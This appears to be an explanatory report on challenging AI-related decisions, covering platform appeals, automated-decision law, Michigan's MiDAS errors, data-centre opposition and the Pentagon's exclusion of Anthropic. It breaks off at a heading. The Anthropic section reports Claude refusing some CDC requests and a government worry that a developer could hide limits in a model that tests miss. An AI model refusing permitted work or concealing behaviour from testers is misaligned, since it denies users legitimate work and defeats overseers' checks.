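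The system works worst for suspended accounts, the nearest equivalent to the security firm's problem. The centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes over suspensions but had received the relevant content for fewer than 150 by the end of March 2026. It overturned about a third of those suspensions. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content, and some sent only the user's short profile biography. Even when a user wins by default, the platform can leave the account closed, and the centre often doesn't find out what happened.

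User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, keeps better records of compliance. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that in 64.9% of its cases the platform handled the content as the body recommended. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok but about 13% for Meta's platforms. These rates include cases in which the body agreed with the platform and nothing had to change, so they make the platforms look slightly more cooperative than they were. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more, but that interest doesn't easily explain the contrast between TikTok and Meta.

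It isn't clear how far these rights extend to AI companies. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first chatbot so classified, and gave it four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). But the Digital Services Act's rules on internal complaints and outside dispute bodies apply to online platforms, which the Act treats separately from search engines. OpenAI's report under the Act covers complaints, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers some features of Claude, so users may have appeal rights over parts of these services. A firm that uses a model through a programming interface probably can't count on these rights.

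### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created its own outside reviewer, the Oversight Board, before the DSA existed. The Board has taken appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram since October 2020, and Meta funds it through a trust that Meta cannot easily take money back from. The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law. The Board can also recommend rule changes, which Meta may refuse but must respond to within 60 days.

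In 2021 the Board received more than a million appeals, decided 20 cases and overturned Meta's decision in 14. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals, issued 53 decisions and overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of them. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that Meta had become worse at moderation. The Board looks for difficult and important cases. In 2023 it also began to publish short decisions on posts that Meta had already restored after the Board asked about them, and each of these counts as an overturned decision.

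For a user, the chance that the Board will pick their case, which was about one in 50,000 in 2021, matters far more than the success rate. For most of its history the Board heard only cases about content, and it first took up Meta's permanent closure of an account in January 2026.

### Decisions that a machine makes about a person

A customer who has lost an account at least knows which company to complain to, but someone judged with the help of AI by an employer, bank or public agency may not.

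Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

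European courts have made it harder for a company to avoid the article on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk click "approve". In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over suspected fraud, because Uber could not show that its staff's review had been much more than a formality. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that companies could more easily automate decisions needed for a contract.

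Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that seriously affects them relies on certain kinds of high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. The organisation that uses the system must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't create a right to have the decision changed.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments that took effect on 27 July had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before those dates.

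Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the United States should have an individual right to contest AI decisions as well. American proposals concentrated on checking systems before use, and Kaminski and Urban think those checks will miss errors that the affected person could point out. They distinguish laws with detailed contestation rules from those with open-ended standards, and laws that provide only a procedure from those that also provide a substantive right to rely on. Article 22 is mostly procedural. It entitles a rejected borrower to contest the refusal but doesn't define what would make it wrong.

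American credit-card law takes the opposite approach. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a billing error, and the law defines what counts as one. The bank must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. A right this detailed is easier to use, but legislators can write one only if they know what kinds of mistake to expect.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

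A formal right of appeal did very little for unemployed people in Michigan. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a computer system that compared benefit claims with employers' records and flagged discrepancies as possible fraud. The agency then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using once they found work. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could be found guilty of fraud without a human reviewing the case. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state took the money from wages and tax refunds.

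People had 30 days to appeal, but many first heard of the accusation when the state took their money. A state review later examined 22,427 findings the system had made on its own and concluded that 93% were wrong. Robert Charette reports later totals in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), where 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings with some human involvement. These figures are much better evidence of the error rate than appeal results would have been, because the state reviewed cases that nobody had appealed.

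The 44% figure also shows the limits of requiring a human in the process. Staff who start from a computer-generated accusation may check it badly, particularly if the agency gives them hundreds to review.

Correcting the errors took about a decade. The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, after a federal lawsuit, and had refunded about $21 million by 2017. People who had lost homes or gone bankrupt also wanted compensation, but the state argued that they had sued too late and couldn't claim damages anyway. The Michigan Supreme Court let the case proceed in July 2022. The state settled for $20 million that October, and a court gave final approval in January 2024.

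### Who can challenge a company's direction?

None of these procedures lets a person object to what a company is trying to become. Shareholders can object, but Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders hold a narrow majority at its parent company, Alphabet. In 2024, Apple's shareholders voted on whether the company should report on its use of AI. About 37% were in favour, which is high for such a proposal, but it failed and would not have bound the company even if it had passed.

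Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake, generally at least 2%, can sue directors for neglecting that purpose. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares and can choose most of the board, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent.

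OpenAI began as a charity, which gave state officials a say over it that they don't have over an ordinary company. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. Former employees, charities and others urged the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, to intervene. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control.

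The two offices let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025. The non-profit got about 26% of the business and the power to appoint its directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the non-profit can stop a model's release. But the non-profit and the business began with nearly the same directors, so Delaware required that, within a year, at least two of the non-profit's directors not sit on the business's board.

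This was one of the few times outsiders changed the structure of a leading AI company. They did so only through officials who had no duty to take their side, and the public cannot enforce the conditions. Elon Musk, who had donated to OpenAI, instead sued it for $150 billion, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. A federal jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

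### Can individual appeals change the rules?

Evelyn Douek argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that lawyers pay too much attention to individual appeals. A company makes its most important choices when it writes the rules and sets the sensitivity of its detection software, before any case arises. One change to that software can affect more people overnight than a dispute body deals with in a year. Appeals Centre Europe checks decisions against each platform's own policies, so a user who objects only to the policy itself will lose. Appeals can also strengthen a company's position, because correcting a few thousand mistakes makes it look fair while it keeps full control of the rules.

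The Oversight Board provides some evidence for the opposite view. In one of its first cases, Instagram's software had removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms, even though the rules allowed the nudity in it. Meta restored the post and, after the Board's recommendations, improved the software. Partly because of that change, Meta sent human reviewers 2,500 posts over 30 days in early 2023 that the software would previously have removed. Meta also began to tell more users which rule they had broken. By the Board's own count, Meta has carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of the Board's more than 300 recommendations, though some of those were modest.

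Meta kept the power to make major policy changes without the Board's consent. In January 2025 the company loosened its rules on hateful content and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. The Board complained that Meta had made the changes hastily and without its usual procedure.

Cases can change how a company applies its rules, and sometimes the rules themselves, if the company doesn't care too much about the outcome. Court rulings have more force. The ruling for the Uber drivers rested on a law that Uber couldn't rewrite, and lawyers could cite the ruling against other companies.

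Someone needs to be able to see patterns across the cases. User Rights publishes anonymised decisions with reasons, so a regulator or journalist could learn which rules a platform repeatedly misapplies. They could learn similar things about Anthropic's detection systems from its 42,000 successful appeals, but the company publishes only a single total.

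## Can communities challenge data centres, and does that limit AI companies' power?

An AI company can close an account or change a model's rules on its own, but it usually needs approval from several public bodies before it can open a data centre. Many of these bodies first hold a hearing or invite comments, so neighbours can object before the decision takes effect. Customers can almost never do this when the company closes an account or changes a model's rules.

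### Where outsiders can object

The best-documented disputes are American. Rules vary by state, but a typical project needs most of these decisions:

| Decision | Who usually decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Town, city or county board | Residents, at hearings and sometimes by referendum; close neighbours may be able to sue |
| Environmental and water permits | State environmental agency, local water supplier | Anyone can usually comment; people directly affected may get a formal hearing |
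| Grid connection | Electricity utility and grid operator | Mainly developers and utilities; neighbours rarely have a formal role |
| Electricity tariffs | State utility commission | Consumer advocates, attorneys general and other customers |
| Tax incentives | Local boards and state legislatures | Residents, at public meetings and at the next election |

Residents have the most influence over zoning, because the officials who decide it live nearby and need their votes. In February 2026 the city council of San Marcos, Texas, refused to rezone land for a 200-megawatt data centre, according to *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects* (Tom's Hardware). A small Missouri town voted out half its council for failing to protect residents from the effects of data-centre construction.

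Anyone who loses before the board, including a developer, can try the courts. *Judge dismisses data center lawsuit* (Raju, 2026) reports that an Illinois judge dismissed a request in November to review Sangamon County's zoning approval for a very large data centre. A developer is suing the city of Gibraltar, Michigan, over a one-year moratorium, according to CBS News' *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium* (2026).

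Environmental permits give objectors fewer grounds for a challenge. The agency checks whether a project would break pollution or water limits, so a town gains nothing by saying it doesn't want the project. Permits also protect nobody if a company operates without one. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) describes 59 unpermitted gas turbines that powered Elon Musk's Colossus 2, and a project that used 29 million gallons of water over 15 months before neighbours noticed that their water pressure had dropped.

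Electricity tariffs affect people far from a data centre because they determine who pays for new power lines. Virginia now makes large technology companies pay for transmission lines that only their own projects need.

Secrecy can make all of these ways to challenge a project less useful. Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before they reveal the site, the eventual user or the amount of water they want. One reason is that landowners would raise their prices if they knew who was buying. But officials may negotiate for months before residents hear of the project, and the formal comment period may last only a few weeks. Some Texas lawmakers want to make all agreements between data centres and municipalities public, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

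Fast-track permits leave less time to object. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 tells federal agencies to speed up approvals for large data centres and find ways to exempt them from detailed environmental review. An exemption can leave objectors without a study they would have cited. But the order doesn't replace local zoning, and many projects need little federal approval.

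### Saline Township

In 2025 the developer Related Digital wanted to build a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI on farmland in Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people. The data centre would use more than a gigawatt of power. The township board refused to rezone the land. Related Digital and the landowners sued under Michigan's rule against exclusionary zoning, which stops a local government from banning a lawful land use entirely if suitable land exists and there is a demonstrated need.

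The township quickly settled. It had to let the project go ahead, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). In return, Related Digital promised to invest $10 million in the township, protect its water and create a fund for eventually dismantling the site.

Kathryn Haushalter, who lives nearby, asked the court to let her join the case so that she could challenge the settlement. *Judge Owdzie Denies Civil Suit Brought By Township Resident Kathryn Haushalter* (Sheldon, 2026) reports two of her arguments: that the township's zoning ordinance barred the board from considering a deal of this kind, and that the board had approved the settlement in a closed session.

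In February 2026, the judge refused Haushalter's request to intervene. A transcript showed that the vote was held in public and that the minutes were wrong. Meerschaert (2026), in *Lawsuit aimed at stopping Saline Township data center rejected*, reports that Haushalter had also missed a 30-day deadline. Her lawyer pointed out in WXYZ's *Judge rules against Saline Township resident's motion to intervene* (2026) that the hearing was only about whether she could take part, so it did not settle whether the township had the authority to make the deal.

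Other residents had hoped for a referendum. In January the board voted to rezone 575 acres for light industry, a decision residents could petition to put to a vote. The board then reversed the rezoning, which left nothing to vote on, and the project could continue anyway because the settlement overrode the zoning, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Reverses Decision to Rezone Land for Data Center*.

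Michigan's utility commission approved the project's contracts with DTE, the local electricity company, without a contested hearing, where outsiders could have called witnesses and demanded documents. The state's attorney general questioned why parts of the contracts were blacked out.

The township did better on tax. Oracle asked for a 50% reduction for 12 years, based on a valuation of $43 billion. The settlement obliged the township to grant a tax break, but in July the board based it on the settlement's valuation of $4.8 billion. The board also added a clause that lets public bodies demand repayment if the project doesn't meet certain commitments.

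The board's first refusal had given the township bargaining power. But $10 million is about 0.02% of $43 billion, and the data centre is going up on the land where the board had refused it. Satellite images show that work on the first building began in May 2026 and on the third in October, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026).

### How many projects has opposition stopped?

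The groups that track opposition count different things. Relae, a climate company, counts projects that community opposition stopped, according to Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026). Heatmap Pro, a market-research service, surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media for cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives its results. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, also includes projects that are only delayed. Its first-quarter figures come from its *Q1 2026* (2026) and its second-quarter figures from Tom's Hardware. The value in the first row comes from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

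| Counted by | Period in 2026 | What counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September | Cancelled | not given | about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |

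Heatmap Pro's total for the third quarter is twice the other estimate for the same months. Heatmap thinks its own figure is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Relae's count for the third quarter was more than double the seven projects of a year earlier. Heatmap found that the projects cancelled in that quarter were worth more than all those cancelled in 2025. The rise may not be steady, since Data Center Watch's figures fell between the first and second quarters of 2026. According to Heatmap, developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026.

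A cancelled project doesn't necessarily mean less computing, because some proposals were speculative and a company may pursue several sites when it needs only one. The effect of protest is also hard to isolate. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, says trouble getting electricity is another big reason for delays.

Construction figures are a better measure of opposition's overall effect. Cleanview found that developers started 8.4 gigawatts of capacity from July to September, 28% less than in the previous quarter but 55% more than a year earlier. October was the second-busiest month on record. There are 58 gigawatts under construction and 65 already operating, so opposition has so far slowed construction only slightly, if at all.

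### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the state's main grid. No project could move forward until the audit was complete. Requests for power had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Developers had to disclose their owners, tax breaks, power and water use, and effects on neighbours. The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped its first group study of large users and stopped approving data centres of 75 megawatts or more to switch on.

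The pause had large exclusions. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that it did not cover data centres under construction that already had approval to connect, those that generate all their own power, or those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. About 50 counties are outside that grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

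In September Abbott also paused environmental permits for data centres. That pause ended in mid-November, before the audit's findings were released, and regulators soon issued SpaceX an air permit for a $24 billion project. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the state utility commission plans to discuss them a week later.

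Abbott stopped hundreds of projects at once, which no township could do. Developers risked losing a grid connection, so they answered questions they might have ignored from a town. By early December, developers of 95% of the projects in the audit had responded. But when ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, only six agreed, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT won't name those that refuse. Residents who want to contest a particular project may learn little from the audit, and they had no power to start the pause or keep it going.

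In November, Texans voted out Governor Abbott and elected Gina Hinojosa, who has promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until lawmakers pass stricter rules. She takes office in January.

### Are fights over single sites a distraction?

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, support local campaigns but worry that they draw attention away from the companies' wealth and political influence. They argue that campaigns tend to defeat early, speculative proposals, while well-funded projects such as the one in Saline survive. A company can tolerate losing many sites if it wins the ones it needs, and it may prefer a debate about buildings to one about how AI should be used in medicine or law. They want states to tax AI computing, regulate AI's uses and limit corporate money in politics, and they want governments to develop public alternatives.

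Karpf, in *the data center bankshot*, replies that local fights are a good way to affect the whole industry. AI companies depend on investors who believe that rapid progress is inevitable. If enough towns slow construction, he argues, investors will stop believing this, the financial bubble will burst, and the companies' leaders will have less power. He also thinks that local and state politicians are more likely to listen than Congress. Zoning is a poor fit for people's worries about AI, but they can at least use it.

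Microsoft takes opposition seriously enough to list it among its operational risks in a securities filing, according to The Independent's *Big Tech's fast-expanding plans for data centers*. The rest of Karpf's argument is more speculative. October's construction figures show no loss of confidence, and a crash could strengthen the richest companies by ruining their rivals. Amazon survived the 2000 crash and became far more powerful.

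The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) argues in *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) that local fights over data centres are connected to the question of who controls advanced AI. It compares communities that companies consult but don't heed with the public's lack of influence over who gets the most advanced models. In both cases the people affected can't change the decision. The comparison is fair, but a remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other. For towns, IHRB recommends community benefit agreements, which commit a developer to things like local jobs and environmental protection, though it concedes that these agreements depend on bargaining power. For advanced models, it recommends independent audits and disclosure of risks before release, which no town can negotiate for itself.

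### Do objections just move the data centres?

Supporters of faster building argue that giving many bodies a veto sends data centres elsewhere and favours the largest companies. Size helps because a large company can spread its risk across several sites. If each contested site has a 50% chance of going ahead, roughly the rate Heatmap found, and the outcomes are independent, a developer with one site has a 50% chance of losing it, while a company with five has only about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of losing them all.

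Rich companies can also wait more easily. Most large projects had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt to join ERCOT's first study, or $25 million for a 500-megawatt data centre, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Under draft rules, a developer that withdrew would have got back only 20% of what remained after the utility's costs.

The evidence that sites move is mostly indirect, because the published totals don't show where developers went next. But developers have a clear incentive to move. Lawyers writing on Mondaq advised those in a hurry to consider routes that avoid ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. A company could also avoid the Texas pause without leaving the state by building its own power plant. Those plants often burn gas, so a rule meant to protect the grid can leave neighbours with dirtier air.

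Opposition has had a clearer effect on the terms companies accept. A week after Abbott's order, more operators had committed to his standards (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). Texas regulators have also proposed a standard contract under which large users would pay the full cost of their connection facilities and let the state audit them. Anyone can comment on it until 14 December. Protest wasn't the only cause of these changes, since the grid couldn't have met the demand anyway.

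None of this has done much to change who controls AI. The reported terms of Saline's settlement put no limits on who may use the models that run there or what OpenAI may do with them, and a zoning board has no authority over either. Lasting statewide pauses could have a larger effect. According to Cleanview, nine states with 41% of the country's planned capacity have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed one. But most of those pledges would affect projects where construction hasn't started. Companies that already own data centres would keep them, and newcomers would find it harder to catch up.

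## How have governments' security decisions about AI been challenged?

A national government can decide who may use an AI model, and it can act within hours if it believes national security is at stake. In 2026 the US government twice used security powers against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded the company from military work after a dispute over how the armed forces could use Claude. In June the Commerce Department issued an export-control order on two of the company's models. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision in two courts, which reached opposite results. It settled with the Commerce Department in 18 days, without a ruling.

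### The contract dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the Pentagon always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

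That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

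The Pentagon had serious reasons for its demand. Voters can remove the politicians who control the armed forces but not Anthropic's management. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. A commander might have to make that call during an attack.

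Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and the government pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Anthropic answered that it had no objection to the operation. It also said that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had since fixed the problem.

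On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court later observed that using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a threat to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

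### The announcement and the two designations

On 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies stopped using Claude that day.

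The formal justification came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page memorandum on 2 March, the next working day. Hegseth signed a determination on 3 March, and Anthropic learned of it by letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and told him "we are very close here". Anthropic's lawyers wrote in their *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the company did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

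Hegseth relied on two statutes that define a supply-chain risk in different words and send disputes to different courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
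| Where to challenge it | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result so far | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Section 4713 of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 normally gives a company notice and 30 days to respond before an agency excludes it, but the agency can act first if it finds an urgent national security interest. Hegseth made that finding. The company may then petition the court within 60 days of being notified, as Hickey explains on the legal site Lawfare. The Act gives no such right to the company's customers.

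### The interim rulings

Anthropic filed challenges in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction that restored the situation before the announcement, though the Pentagon could still choose another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

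The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The three judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they thought the harm was mainly financial and fell on one company, while a stay would have meant judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital technology during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

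For the next few months, Anthropic was therefore partly excluded from federal work. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the company could not take Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude as long as they kept it out of their Pentagon work.

### The judgment for Anthropic

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for speaking in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth's post had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about supply-chain risk in the years before the dispute became public.

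Lin also found that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting. Michael had warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could have explained in one letter that a model on a military system doesn't change once it is installed, that the company has no access to it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it.

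The government eventually stopped defending that claim. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* quotes the government's new "true concern", that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a future model before delivering it and that military tests might miss them. This is a better argument, because nobody can yet inspect a large model well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. But it applies to every developer, and the government admitted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was that it didn't trust the company. Lin added that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so there was plenty of time for a hearing before that happened.

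Lin held that § 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary. Congress also required Hegseth to explain to its committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his letters contained no such explanation. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, so the person negotiating with Anthropic also judged whether it was dangerous.

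The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic, which made that part of the case the easiest to decide. Lin set aside the designation and granted a permanent injunction. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, as well as its claims against agencies that had taken no action.

### The judgment for the government

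Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under § 4713 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The case depended heavily on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word must refer to something hostile because it ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. The majority gave it an ordinary dictionary meaning, to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On this reading the supplier's motive is irrelevant, so Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to decline certain tasks. The majority did not dispute Lin's reading of § 3252, where "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostile intent more clearly.

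Katsas then asked whether the Pentagon had grounds for concern. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. Claude had refused government requests before, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left officials unsure what else it might refuse. A wrong guess could get people killed, and judges are poorly placed to make it for the military. Katsas had said at the hearing in May that the model would be unpredictable whatever the company intended, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

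The majority also accepted that no milder measure would have been enough. National Law Review reports that the majority let Hegseth make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, which would have been slow and expensive. The majority doubted that the label had hurt Anthropic much, since investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion by then.

On due process, the majority held that a chance to object afterwards was enough because the Pentagon had to act quickly. War with Iran had begun within days of the dispute, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. Anthropic got to respond, but its answers didn't change Hegseth's mind. The Pentagon's decision on reconsideration came in early June, three months after the exclusion took effect, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic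 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The majority agreed that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech but did not think they had caused the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic's leaders published articles calling for limits. In the majority's view, Anthropic lost the business because it refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

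Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it and concluded that Congress was worried about deception and subversion. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Her objection is hard to answer if the definition has no other limit. Lawyers writing in National Law Review point out that a software company able to cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and that anyone who can send out an update could "manipulate" a program. The government must still show that the risk is significant and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but these requirements do little to constrain it if a court accepts its word on both.

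### Can both courts be right?

They can both be right about the statutes, whose wording differs. Their findings about why Hegseth acted are harder to reconcile, since he made both designations on the same day over the same dispute. Lin had more to consider, including the president's order and the ban on unrelated business. Those measures went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to protect its systems, which made a motive of punishment more plausible.

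There is good evidence for each account of the motive. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the clause. A company that had refused privately might well have been excluded too. But Michael's memorandum expressly counted statements to the press as part of the risk, so it is difficult to conclude that they played no part in the exclusion. The government had also told Lin that Anthropic might tamper with a model whatever the contract said, which makes it doubtful that signing would have removed the supposed danger.

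How courts treat skipped procedures matters even more for contestability. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's petition for rehearing quotes the majority as finding that an earlier hearing "would not have affected" the decision, so omitting it did no harm. By that logic, people have less right to be heard when an official is more stubborn. Lin took the opposite view, relying on an August decision in which the D.C. Circuit itself had refused to presume that a hearing would be useless. In that case, the Pentagon had labelled Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, a Chinese military company without telling it first.

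### What the exclusion does now

Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly important legal question. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, but a dissent and a conflicting judgment in California make a rehearing more likely.

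Until then, the government's single victory keeps Claude out of Pentagon work. Contractors have to find out where they use it, directly or inside other companies' software, and stop if their contract requires it. The ban covers anything they do "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether that includes a payroll program that runs on Claude, and National Law Review expects some firms to drop Anthropic altogether to be safe. The effect may then be close to that of the wider ban that the government admitted it had no power to impose.

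These contractors could not petition the D.C. Circuit themselves. Trade associations, retired officers, former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic, but this only let them add arguments to Anthropic's case.

### The export-control order

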